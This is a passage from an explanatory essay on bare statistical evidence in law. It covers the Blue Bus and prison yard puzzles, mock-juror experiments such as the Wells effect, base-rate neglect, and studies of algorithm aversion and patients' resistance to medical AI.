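In a simple example, deciding cases by market share removes only Red Bus's incentive to take care, although Enoch and Fisher say that both companies would have less reason to. Suppose that Blue Bus causes four unexplained accidents a year if it is careful and eight if it is careless, and that Red Bus causes two. If Blue Bus has to pay for all of them, it pays for six when it is careful and ten when it is careless. It therefore has to pay for four more accidents if it is careless, just as it would if courts always knew whose bus was involved. Red Bus pays for none, however badly it drives. The rule is still unfair to Blue Bus, which has to pay for Red Bus's accidents as well as its own.

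Chiao doubts that the effect on behaviour is generally large. Most people know little about the law of evidence, and many would refrain from assaulting a guard because it is wrong. A large company with lawyers is more likely to change its behaviour. Enoch and Fisher accept that, on their view, a court has no practical reason to refuse the statistics where incentives are not at stake or other considerations outweigh them.

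### Treating people as individuals

Some writers object to bare statistics on moral grounds. David Wasserman, whom Ross quotes, argued in the early 1990s that relying on them "ignores the defendant's capacity to diverge from his associates". Jones could have refused to join the others, and convicting him because they attacked the guard seems to treat him as if he could not decide for himself.

Enoch and Fisher reply that this confuses evidence with a theory of human action. A court can infer from the figure that Jones probably attacked the guard without believing he was bound to. It would punish him for the attack, not for having been in the yard. The moral objection also does little to explain the Blue Bus case, where it is hard to see whose individuality a court would insult by relying on market share. The objection has more force for statistics about race or sex. Ross notes that relying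 on these could add to a pattern of oppression, or expose some groups to an unfairly high risk of wrongful conviction.

In Gardiner's version, a court wrongs an innocent person if it convicts him and its only explanation is that it wins some and loses some. Chiao finds this mysterious. An innocent man who spends years in prison is wronged just as much if a witness misidentified him, and it would be strange to give him less compensation. This seems right about the harm, but Jones could still complain that nobody tried to find out what he did. His complaint is strong if there was a camera that investigators never checked, and much weaker if they looked everywhere and found nothing.

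Chiao traces unease about using algorithms in court to the same intuition. Proving a claim about many similar people seems very different from proving it about the one person in court. Machine-learning systems seem to provide only the first kind of proof, because they compare each case with patterns in past data.

Statistical judgments are hard to separate from individual ones. In one of Chiao's examples, an algorithm predicts whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit another crime, using age, sex and the alleged offence. In another, a judge considers those facts along with the person's demeanour, work and drug use. The judge is also generalising from other people, and may never have checked whether those generalisations are correct. Even treating someone as an individual therefore involves generalising. It might mean considering more facts about the person, which an algorithm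 could also do.

### Doubt about the model

Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, think the invented cases have misled philosophers. Readers of the prison yard story have to accept the 99% without question and believe that no camera could help. They may be unable to do this, because real statistics are so often wrong. They may also dislike singling out one prisoner when all 100 are equally likely to be guilty. Steele and Colyvan say they have no strong intuition against convicting all 100.

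They locate the main problem in "meta-uncertainty", which is doubt about the statistical model that produced a figure or about whether it applies to the case. The figure itself does not include this doubt. To see how much difference it can make, we need the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio of 1 leaves it where it was. To update a probability, we write it as odds and multiply:

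odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

One of their pairs of bus cases shows how this works. In the first, Blue Bus runs 60% of the buses on the street. In the second, it runs half of them, and Mrs. Brown, who is not colour-blind in this version, says that the bus was blue. She gets the colour right 60% of the time, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. That raises the odds that the bus was blue from 1 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. In the first case the odds are 1.5 from the start, and nothing about the accident changes them. Both cases end at the same probability, but only the second contains evidence that would probably have been different if a red bus had hit her.

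Their main example is the real case of John Puckett. In 2004, investigators in California compared DNA from the 1972 murder of a nurse with 338,000 profiles in a database, and only Puckett's matched. An expert said a random person would have a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching. The jury, which also heard that Puckett had lived in the area and had a conviction for sexual assault, found him guilty. If the culprit is certain to match, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 million.

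This assumes that the DNA came from the killer and that the laboratory made no mistakes. If there was an even chance that it came from somebody else, the top of the fraction falls from 1 to about 0.5, and the ratio is at most half as large. With a 25% chance, about three-quarters of it remains. Mistakes that create false matches can do much more damage because they increase the bottom of the fraction. Suppose that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mix-up that would make an innocent man appear to match:

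1 / (0.0001 + 0.00000091) ≈ 9,900

The ratio has fallen by more than 99%, and quoting a rarer DNA profile would hardly raise it again.

Steele and Colyvan accept that all evidence is open to doubts of this kind, but think bare statistics are especially vulnerable. A precise figure can distract people from errors that are hard to quantify, whereas almost everybody knows to ask whether a witness had a clear view. Bare statistics also provide only one line of support. With a DNA match, a second laboratory test would guard against a mistake in the first, but not against a contaminated sample. A second sample from the scene might deal with contamination, but not with a flaw in the science of DNA matching. Steele and Colyvan compare relying on one line of evidence to booking the last flight that will arrive in time for an important meeting, which may be fine but gives a sensible traveller reason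 to check the details again.

This account gives courts a good reason to care, because doubting a model means doubting the accuracy of its results. It explains much less about the invented prison yard case, where the 99% figure is correct by stipulation. Anyone who still refuses to convict Jones must either doubt that stipulation or have some other reason.

### Tracking the truth over many cases

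Chiao accepts that evidence should track the truth but rejects sensitivity as the way to measure it. Sensitivity depends on what would have happened in one alternative situation, in which Jones is innocent. Chiao proposes measuring how well a method separates the guilty from the innocent over many cases. He calls this diagnosticity, because doctors assess medical tests in a similar way.

Suppose a test detects 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 20% of people without it. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If 10% of the population has the disease, a third of the positive results are correct. If 30% has it, about two-thirds are correct. How far to trust a result therefore depends partly on the base rate, and a court that ignored it would probably make more mistakes.

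In the prison yard, the method is to convict anyone who was there. Its likelihood ratio depends on whom we count. Among the 100 prisoners, everyone was in the yard, whether guilty or innocent, so the ratio is 1/1 = 1 and the method distinguishes nobody. But suppose that the investigation began with the whole town, including 9,900 people who were somewhere else and had nothing to do with the attack. There are now 9,901 innocent people, of whom one was in the yard:

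1 / (1/9,901) = 9,901

Both starting points lead to the same odds of guilt:

| Starting group | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 prisoners | 99 to 1 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| The whole town | 99 to 9,901 | 9,901 | 99 to 1 |

Chiao concludes that the statistic looks useless only because the story begins after the statistic has ruled out the rest of the town. This is a good point about the puzzle, but it does not settle the case against Jones, because Chiao himself says a method should get no credit for excluding people nobody suspected. If everyone knew from the start that the attackers were in the yard, the ratio among the real suspects is 1.

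The remaining argument is based on results. Convicting all 100 prisoners would produce one mistaken verdict, while acquitting them all would produce 99. If only these mistakes matter, a court should convict unless it thinks that convicting an innocent person is more than 99 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

### The cost of refusing

Krauss thinks that other scholars have paid too little attention to these mistakes. They usually discuss fairness to the defendant, but when a court rejects accurate evidence, it harms victims, their families and the people a guilty defendant may hurt next. He presumes that courts should give all relevant evidence its due, and argues that nobody has found a good enough reason to make an exception for statistics. In his view, statistics alone should be able to support a verdict, even in a criminal trial.

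Ross makes a narrower argument about people who have only statistical evidence to offer. Workers with asbestos-related diseases have often inhaled the dust for many years under several employers, and it may be impossible to show which exposure made them ill. British courts have allowed statistical evidence of increased risk to establish an employer's responsibility. If courts insisted on individualized evidence, such claims would fail because of how the disease develops, however careless the employer had been. The DES claims against drug manufacturers raised a similar problem. Elsewhere, Ross has asked whether statistical evidence might be more acceptable in prosecutions for sexual crimes, where conviction rates are persistently low. He does not defend its use in every case, and he sees moral considerations both for and against it.

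The demand for individualized evidence can also protect the powerful, as one of Chiao's examples shows. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a black man on death row in Georgia presented an analysis showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to receive a death sentence than people who killed black victims. The US Supreme Court was willing to assume that the analysis was sound, but it rejected his claim by five votes to four because he had not shown that any official discriminated against him personally. Thomson might have disagreed with the majority, since she thought statistics could count as individualized evidence when discrimination would explain them.

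Refusing to rely on a statistic therefore does the most harm when no better evidence can exist, as with some of the asbestos claims, and much less when somebody could have checked a camera or a timetable. In the latter cases, the arguments from incentives and from doubt about the model are both reasons to ask for more evidence, and a court can accept them without valuing anything above accuracy and good behaviour.

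Each account suggests a question that people could ask about a group statistic outside court as well:

| Account | What may be missing | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Causal link | A connection between the evidence and this case | Did the fact in question help to produce the evidence? |
| Sensitivity | A conclusion that depends on the truth | If the claim were false, would we still believe it? |
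| Normic support | A reason to be surprised by an error | If we turn out to be wrong, will anyone need to explain why? |
| Model doubt | A second, independent line of support | Does the figure apply here, and what else do we have if it does not? |
| Incentives | A reward for behaving well | Would better behaviour lead to a better result? |
| Moral treatment | Attention to the individual | Has anyone looked at what this person did? |
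| The sceptics' reply | Possibly nothing important | Would we make fewer mistakes by ignoring the figure, and who would bear the cost? |

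## Why do mock jurors resist bare statistics?

Philosophers writing about the prison yard have mostly relied on their own reactions, but the psychologist Gary Wells tested other people's in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992). He asked them to act as jurors in a lawsuit modelled on the Blue Bus case. A bus swerves on a county road and kills Mrs. Prob's dog. Mrs. Prob is colour-blind and cannot say what colour the bus was. Only two companies use the road, one with blue buses and the other with grey, and she sues the Blue Bus Company.

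In one version, an official testified that Blue Bus accounted for 80% of the bus traffic on the road. In another, the evidence came from an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes' drive away, who had written "blue bus" in his logbook ten minutes before the accident. Records showed that he got the colour right 80% of the time, whichever colour the bus was.

Both groups of mock jurors put the probability that a blue bus had killed the dog at about 80%. But only 8.2% of those who heard the traffic figure found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of those who heard from the attendant. Psychologists use the term "Wells effect" for cases like this, where mock jurors give different verdicts on two kinds of evidence even though they think the event is equally probable given either one.

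The result is awkward for a common theory of how jurors decide. Niedermeier (1999), in *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making*, describes a family of "threshold models", in which a juror keeps a running estimate of the probability that the defendant is responsible, revises it with each new piece of evidence and compares the final figure with a cutoff:

find the defendant liable if P(responsible | all the evidence) > threshold

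Wells had told everyone to follow the civil standard of proof, so both groups should have used a threshold of just over 50%. If they also assigned the same probability, the model predicts that they would reach the same verdicts.

### The tyre tracks

The mock jurors may have disliked the traffic figure because it had nothing to do with that particular accident. Mrs. Prob could have quoted it after any accident on the road. To test this, Wells wrote a version in which an official took prints of the tyre tracks at the scene and compared them with all ten of each company's buses. The tracks matched eight of the blue buses and two of the grey ones.

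This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Since the companies have the same number of buses, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. The mock jurors again gave probabilities close to that, and most ruled for the company. In a fourth version, the official used a matching technique that was correct 80% of the time, and testified that he believed a blue bus had killed the dog. This time most jurors ruled against the company. The tyre-track figures below are the approximate ones that Niedermeier reports.

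| Version | Evidence against Blue Bus | Found the company liable |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | It runs 80% of the buses on the road. | 8.2% |
| Weigh attendant | An attendant who is right 80% of the time logged a blue bus. | 67.1% |
| Tyre tracks | The tracks match 80% of its buses and 20% of the other company's. | Under 20% |
| Tyre-track belief | An official whose method is right 80% of the time believes it was a blue bus. | Nearly 70% |

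The tracks are individualized evidence by Thomson's test, because the bus that killed the dog made them. Yet the mock jurors treated them much like the traffic figure, so whatever makes people resist bare statistics seems to make them resist some physical evidence too.

Wells proposed that people want evidence whose truth depends on the fact in dispute. If a grey bus had killed the dog, the official who believed it was a blue bus would have been wrong, and so, presumably, would the attendant's logbook. But it would still be true that Blue Bus runs 80% of the traffic, and that the tracks match eight blue buses and two grey ones. Wells's proposal resembles what philosophers call sensitivity, but the two differ on the tyre tracks. A grey bus would probably have left different tracks, so someone who cared only about sensitivity should have found the tracks about as persuasive as the attendant.

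### Imagining the grey bus

Wells's explanation did not last long. Niedermeier and colleagues ran three experiments in 1999 to compare it with several others. Tripp (2010) describes the experiments in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*. To test whether people simply prefer to rely on another person's judgment, the team replaced the witness with a computer program that gave a conclusion about whether Blue Bus was responsible. The mock jurors accepted the program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's. The team also tested whether people want somebody to state the conclusion for them, but verdicts did not differ significantly between witnesses who stated it and those who did not.

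Niedermeier and colleagues found the most consistent support for an explanation they called ease of simulation. Jurors are more reluctant to rule against a defendant when they can easily imagine how somebody else might have done it. In the original tyre-track version, two grey buses have tyres that match the tracks completely, so jurors can easily picture one of them on the road that morning. The researchers wrote another version in which the tracks were only a partial match, which should make the grey bus harder to picture. Wells's theory gives no obvious reason for this to matter, since the findings about the tyres would remain true whichever bus was responsible.

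The theory can also explain the weigh attendant case. Someone who hears the traffic figure only has to imagine a grey bus, while someone who hears from the attendant also has to imagine why he wrote down the wrong colour. This is close to the philosopher Martin Smith's idea that some mistakes need explaining and others do not. But ease of simulation cannot be the full explanation, because direct measures of what people imagined accounted for only part of the difference in their verdicts.

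Niedermeier ran four more experiments on the same lawsuit for his dissertation. Mock jurors generally ruled against Blue Bus less often when they could imagine another explanation. He connected this with the finding by psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie that jurors arrange the evidence into a story and then look for the verdict that fits it best. On their account, a second coherent story lowers confidence in the first. Pennington and Hastie had paid little attention to cases where the evidence itself suggests a second story, as the tyre tracks do by matching two grey buses.

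Earlier experiments had shown that alternative explanations can change the probabilities people give. In one that Niedermeier describes, people read about an unusual event and several equally plausible explanations for it. They gave a particular explanation an average probability of about 33% when there were three and about 20% when there were five. But in murder mysteries that began with one main suspect, adding suspects did not reliably weaken people's belief that the first was guilty. A lawsuit is more like the murder mysteries, because Mrs. Prob has already named Blue Bus. That may be why thinking about the grey buses affects verdicts even when the stated probability stays near 80%.

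The legal scholar Kevin Heller extended the theory to criminal trials in *The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence* (2006). He argues that jurors acquit when they can imagine a scenario in which the defendant is innocent, and that this is usually easier with circumstantial evidence, such as fingerprints or DNA, than with an eyewitness or a confession. A juror can accept that a fingerprint belongs to the defendant and still imagine him visiting the house the week before the crime. Heller thinks this causes wrong verdicts, because known false convictions suggest that eyewitnesses and confessions are normally less reliable than physical evidence.

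In a third study from 1999, Sykes and Johnson expected people to rule against Blue Bus if they would be surprised to learn that a grey bus had killed the dog. According to Tripp, surprise helped to explain verdicts when a witness said he believed a blue bus had killed the dog, but not when the mock jurors had only the probabilities.

### Moving the verdict without moving the probability

Hal Arkes, a psychologist at Ohio State University, and two colleagues asked what affects a verdict besides probability, rather than looking for the one thing that bare statistics lack. *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making* (Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes, 2012) reports five experiments. The first reproduced the Wells effect. The fourth compared a base rate with information about a witness's reliability, and again produced very similar probabilities but very different verdicts.

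In their third and most revealing experiment, they added a second witness whose evidence was worthless, with a likelihood ratio of 1. This witness named either the same bus company as the first, useful witness or the other one. The mock jurors seem to have recognised that the new testimony was uninformative, since the probability they gave for Blue Bus did not change, but their verdicts changed significantly.

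Probability still influenced verdicts. In their fifth experiment, Arkes and colleagues varied how well the evidence distinguished one company from the other. This changed both the mock jurors' probability estimates and their verdicts, and the change in estimates accounted for the change in verdicts. In the second experiment, however, affirmative and negative evidence affected estimates and verdicts differently, even when the two were equally informative. Arkes and colleagues concluded that probability is only one of several things that determine a verdict, and that the law assumes a closer connection between probability and verdicts than there is.

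Mock jurors are swayed even by a witness whose testimony is worthless, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are applying a sound principle about evidence. Neither sensitivity nor a causal connection would justify their response. Ease of simulation explains it better, since a witness who says "grey" might help a juror picture a grey bus even if the juror does not believe him.

In an undergraduate thesis that Arkes supervised, Tripp tested whether people estimate probabilities by quick intuition and reach verdicts by slower reasoning. She asked students to memorise a sequence of either two or seven colours while they judged the case. If verdicts need more thought, the students memorising seven colours should have relied on the probability, and the difference between the two kinds of evidence should have disappeared. In the versions with 80% evidence, it did not clearly disappear.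 Among the students memorising seven colours, 73% ruled against the company on the attendant's evidence and 46% on the tyre tracks, but the groups were so small that even this difference was not statistically significant.

The thesis is more useful as a replication. Some of its versions used 40% in place of 80%. Across all versions, 44% of the students who read about the attendant found Blue Bus liable, against 24% of those who read about the tracks. The tyre-track group gave fewer verdicts against the company even though, in the 80% versions, its average probability was higher, at 77% against 69%. The size of the gap in verdicts is uncertain because the study had only 92 usable participants.

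### Base-rate neglect is a different mistake

The Wells effect is different from people's trouble with base rates, which psychologists had known about for years. The usual demonstration of that trouble is the cab problem, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised. In a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, a cab hits someone and drives off. A witness says it was blue. Tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

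The most common answer is 80%. To see why this is wrong, imagine 100 such accidents involving a typical mix of cabs:

- Blue cabs cause 15, and the witness correctly calls 12 of them blue (80% of 15).
- Green cabs cause 85, and the witness wrongly calls 17 of them blue (20% of 85).

The witness says "blue" 29 times and is right 12 of those times. The probability that the cab was blue is therefore 12/29, or about 41%. People who answer 80% take the witness's accuracy as the answer and ignore how rare blue cabs are.

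Wells's mock jurors understood the base rate but would not act on it. The traffic figure put the probability at 80%, and their own estimates were roughly the same. This error is different from ignoring the base rate, and the two can even lead to opposite verdicts. Someone who answers 80% to the cab problem would presumably hold the blue cab company liable, although it is more likely that a green cab did it. Most of Wells's jurors did not hold the Blue Bus Company liable, although they thought it was probably responsible.

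The cab problem does contain one clue about the Wells effect. 1cademy's *The Green and Blue cab example of causes trump statistics* describes a second version, in which the two companies have equally many cabs but green cabs are involved in 85% of accidents. The correct answer is still 41%, but people's estimates are much closer to it than in the first version. The new figure suggests that the green company's drivers are reckless, whereas the old one was only the company's share of the cabs. People seem more willing to use a base rate when it suggests a cause, as we would expect from Thomson's account.

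Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) offer a newer account of such mistakes in *How People Use Statistics*. They found that people's answers to standard probability problems cluster around several values and shift with changes in wording that should not matter. In their model, people notice the most prominent features of each possibility and use only the statistics connected with those features. In the cab problem, someone who concentrates on the witness will then answer 80%, and someone who concentrates on the cabs may answer 15%.

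Mock jurors in criminal cases also misjudge probabilities. In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) gave undergraduates written evidence that a suspect and the culprit shared a characteristic, and told them how common that characteristic was. The undergraduates made more mistakes when that figure was given as a conditional probability than when it was given as a percentage. The best-known mistake of this kind is the prosecutor's claim about the matching couple in *Collins*.

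Better explanations and clearer wording may help people who get the probability wrong. They offer much less to someone who already has it right.

### Is it numbers, inference or groups?

More recent experiments suggest that the reluctance extends beyond buses, and even beyond statistics about groups. In *Verbal and Numeric Eyewitness Confidence* (Pennekamp, 2025), 468 mock jurors read about an eyewitness who identified a suspect. Some read that the witness was "certain" or "uncertain", and others that the witness was 88% or 28% confident. The jurors were more likely to convict when the witness's confidence was expressed in words. An eyewitness is the standard example of individualized evidence, so the number alone may have made some people hesitate. But "certain" also sounds stronger than 88%, which would explain part of the difference without any dislike of numbers.

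Eyal Zamir, Ilana Ritov and their co-authors think people dislike having to infer that someone is liable. They call this the anti-inference bias. *Seeing is Believing* (Zamir, Ritov and Teichman, 2014) describes four experiments comparing direct evidence of the disputed act with evidence from which a juror would have to infer it. The experiments controlled for whether the evidence was statistical, what probability people gave, and how easily the evidence ruled out other explanations. People were still less willing to impose liability on the basis of indirect evidence.

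This is good evidence that the explanations based on statistics and imagination are incomplete. But the anti-inference bias does not replace them, because it fits Wells's own results poorly. The weigh attendant never saw the accident, so jurors had to infer from his logbook and the driving time that the bus he weighed was the one that killed the dog, and two-thirds of them were willing to do so.

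*New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence* (Zamir, Harlev and Ritov, 2016) reports seven further experiments on when the bias appears. It was much weaker when people were deciding whether to give someone a benefit than when they were deciding whether to impose liability. The researchers connect this with loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would value an equal gain. The experiments did not show that people demand direct evidence more strongly when the penalty is heavier. Simple attempts to correct the bias did not remove it. The researchers concluded that it reflects mainly conscious views about what is right, and only partly a belief that indirect evidence is less reliable.

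Other experiments suggest that people resist bare statistics because they describe a group rather than an individual case. In *Is Probabilistic Evidence a Source of Knowledge?*, Friedman and Turri asked people whether characters in short stories knew something or only believed it. In one story, Abigail says correctly that a stranger's lottery ticket is a loser. In another, she says correctly that a striped animal at the zoo is a zebra, although her son suggests it might be a painted mule. Only 11% said she knew the ticket was a loser, while 78% said she knew the animal was a zebra. The result held among people who thought her belief was justified and that she could have been wrong.

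The stories differ in many ways, so Friedman and Turri wrote a closer pair. Mary sees a dancing bear in the street and wonders whether it is a person in a costume. When she "considers the odds" and concludes that the bear is real, 42% of participants said she knew it was. When she looks carefully, 74% did. She may simply have learned more by looking, as Friedman and Turri acknowledge. Later experiments led them to conclude that people distrust reasoning from a population to one of its members, and are more willing to say that someone knows something when the probabilistic evidence is specific to the case. That would explain the traffic version of the bus case well, but the tyre-track version less well, since those tracks came from the accident.

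No single explanation covers all these results. Ease of simulation explains most of the bus experiments, but Zamir and his co-authors still found reluctance after allowing for how easily the evidence ruled out other explanations. People may have several motives for refusing, and these may differ from person to person.

### What a paper trial leaves out

Friedman and Turri report that Wells found judges, like students, typically unwilling to rely on bare statistics. Rachlinski and Wistrich review experiments on judicial decisions and conclude that judges rely heavily on intuition, although they sometimes resist errors that other adults make. Unlike students, judges have learned the law of evidence and may refuse the traffic figure because of decisions such as *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, in which case the refusal reveals little about human psychology.

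The probabilities participants reported in these experiments may not reflect what they believed. As Tripp points out, they could copy the figure from the page. A mock juror might write "80%" because the official said so, while privately suspecting that something was missing. This juror would appear to show the Wells effect but would actually be following a threshold model with a lower, unreported probability. Tribe's jurors, who wonder why the plaintiff has nothing better to offer, would behave this way. Not everyone in Tripp's experiment copied the figure, since the average answers were 74% for the 80% evidence and 45% for the 40% evidence, but that does not rule out private doubts. Similarly, the worthless witness's testimony in Arkes's third experiment might have changed what people thought without changing the number they wrote down.

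Some participants may also have misunderstood the task. Tripp gave 152 students a short definition of the civil standard of proof, then immediately asked them what it meant. Thirty-eight, a quarter, got it wrong. She excluded them, but in an experiment without such a check, people like them could find for the company because they thought the law required near certainty. Such confusion cannot easily explain why the two kinds of evidence produced different verdicts, since each group should include about as many confused people. But it could make the share who refuse to act on statistics look larger than it is.

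These lawsuits were fictional, so a wrong verdict could not leave a real Mrs. Prob uncompensated or make a real bus company pay by mistake, and participants could not ask for more evidence, such as the company's timetable. Real jurors also deliberate together, which could matter a great deal here. Hans's *Juries Judging Science* discusses what deliberation adds to jurors' handling of scientific evidence. At the rates Wells found, an average jury of twelve would begin with one person against the company on the traffic figure, and eight on the attendant's evidence. If majorities usually persuade the rest, real juries would differ between the two kinds of evidence even more than his individual jurors did, but the difference might shrink if one person can persuade the other eleven that 80% is enough.

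It is also unclear how far the findings apply outside the United States. Tripp's participants were psychology students at Ohio State, and Friedman and Turri recruited only American residents online. People who grew up with a different legal system, or without juries, might hold companies responsible for different things.

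## Do people demand more of a machine than of a person with the same record?

Wells's mock jurors trusted an attendant who was 80% reliable more than an 80% base rate. Other psychologists have compared people with machines in a similar way. They give the two equal records, or give the machine the better one, and see which one participants rely on. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm that performs as well as a person or better. The algorithm can be anything from a simple formula to the software that drives a taxi.

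This reluctance can lead to worse predictions, because even simple formulas often predict well. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies that predicted people's health or behaviour, in which algorithms did 10% better on average than human forecasters.

### After the first mistakes

In the first of the five experiments, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read details of real applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had later done compared with classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. A statistical model based on hundreds of past students made predictions from the same information.

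Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, earning $1 for each forecast within five points.

The model missed by an average of 22 points and the participants by 27, so choosing the model would have earned them about $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had just seen it do better than they did. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose themselves.

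The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, although their errors were about twice as large as the model's. It also happened when they chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride in their own judgment cannot be the full explanation. In the smaller of the two airline experiments, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better, but it was significant in a repeat with 1,036 participants.

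Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline experiment, people had to guess how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right, and how many they would:

| | Guess by people who had seen no forecasts | Guess by people who had seen both | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| The participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

Experience made both guesses more accurate, and people still expected the model to get more states right, but they erred when choosing a forecaster. Among participants who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had watched it chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not. People who said they were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster mostly chose the human.

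Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. That can be a good reason to forgive a person, but people could not have learned from their mistakes here, because nobody received feedback during the paid forecasts.

Another of the participants' answers is closer to the demand for individualized evidence. They rated people as better than the model at "treating each student individually" when the forecasts were about students, but did not think people had this advantage when the forecasts were about states. These questions were meant only to explore possible explanations, but the answers suggest that people especially want individual attention when a forecast is about a person.

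### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants in these experiments who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human, although some researchers have cited the experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. In their own experiments, they gave everyone the same advice but told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

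In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and guessed again. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average score was 0.45 when the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice but only to 149 on other people's. The man weighed 164 pounds, so those who trusted the algorithm more made more accurate estimates.

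Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people predicted the chart positions of songs, and even when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give more weight to advice from people, but participants had done the opposite.

The two sets of experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Logg's participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes, and in most of the experiments they compared it with other people. When Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task and let people choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be overconfidence in oneself. Expertise seems to increase this overconfidence. National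 security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a review that combined the results of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and their colleagues propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and do not think the decision needs to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise, they prefer a person. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales.

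When AI seemed capable and the task did not need a personal approach, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50, a moderate difference. The review relied on coders to judge both conditions in each setting. The studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that these two conditions caused the difference in preference.

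In another review, of two decades of experiments on consumers, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) find a smaller average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They conclude that resistance depends heavily on the setting, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how people will react to a particular machine.

If Qin and Lu are right, better statistics should do more to persuade people to use a driverless taxi than an AI doctor. Few passengers need a taxi to drive in a way that suits them personally, so evidence that it drives better than a person might be enough to persuade them. A patient may accept that the AI is more accurate and still want someone to consider what is different about her.

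### Patients who think they are different

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that when a human and an AI offered comparable care, people were less likely to use the AI. They would also pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the reverse. The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the concern that an AI will overlook a patient's unusual characteristics and circumstances.

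Five of their experiments tested this explanation. In one, people who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more strongly. In another, worry about being overlooked helped explain the resistance. In the other three, the researchers changed the situation to remove the worry, and the resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalized, when the patient was somebody else, and when the AI only advised a human who made the decision.

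The worry can be justified even if both providers have the same overall accuracy. Suppose that a doctor diagnoses 84% of patients correctly, whether they are typical or unusual. An AI is right about 90% of typical patients, who make up four-fifths of the total, but only 60% of unusual ones:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

The doctor and the AI have identical records, but an unusual patient should prefer the doctor and a typical one should prefer the AI. The published 84% comes from the wrong reference class for both patients. A patient with other illnesses has a sound statistical reason to ask how the AI performs on people who share them.

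The experiment about other patients makes this defence less convincing. If people were worried about rare conditions, they should have worried for others too. Instead, they seem to have thought they were unusual and other people were not, which cannot be true of most of them. Calling the care "personalized" was also enough to remove the resistance, which is troubling because a company can add that word without improving its diagnoses.

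This demand resembles the one in the Blue Bus case, but an AI that examines a patient's scan is using evidence about that patient. Its accuracy rate corresponds to the weigh attendant's 80% record, and mock jurors were as willing to rely on a computer program as on a witness. Patients who resist medical AI must therefore be objecting to something more than a base rate alone. They may accept that the AI has examined them but doubt that it has detected what matters.

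A better record can also overcome resistance to AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) argued that people in Longoni's experiments preferred the AI when it was more accurate than the human. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, the average ratings for a more accurate AI ranged from 4.64 to 5.97. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni and her co-authors agreed that people weigh the type of provider against accuracy and price. In an experiment that varied all three, the type of provider mattered most, followed closely by accuracy. But accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and a larger gap might well have counted for more.

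Later experiments suggest other reasons for the resistance. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people see algorithms as hard to understand but overestimate how well they understand a doctor's decisions. People may therefore ask an AI for a real explanation when they have never had one from a doctor.

The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* reports, from five studies, that people were less willing to follow an AI than a human when told that their symptoms needed no medical care. The difference was larger among people who were more anxious about their health. People have reason to be careful with good news, since missing a serious illness usually does more harm than an unnecessary appointment. A doctor's false reassurance is just as dangerous, so this caution does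 not explain why people held the AI to a higher standard.

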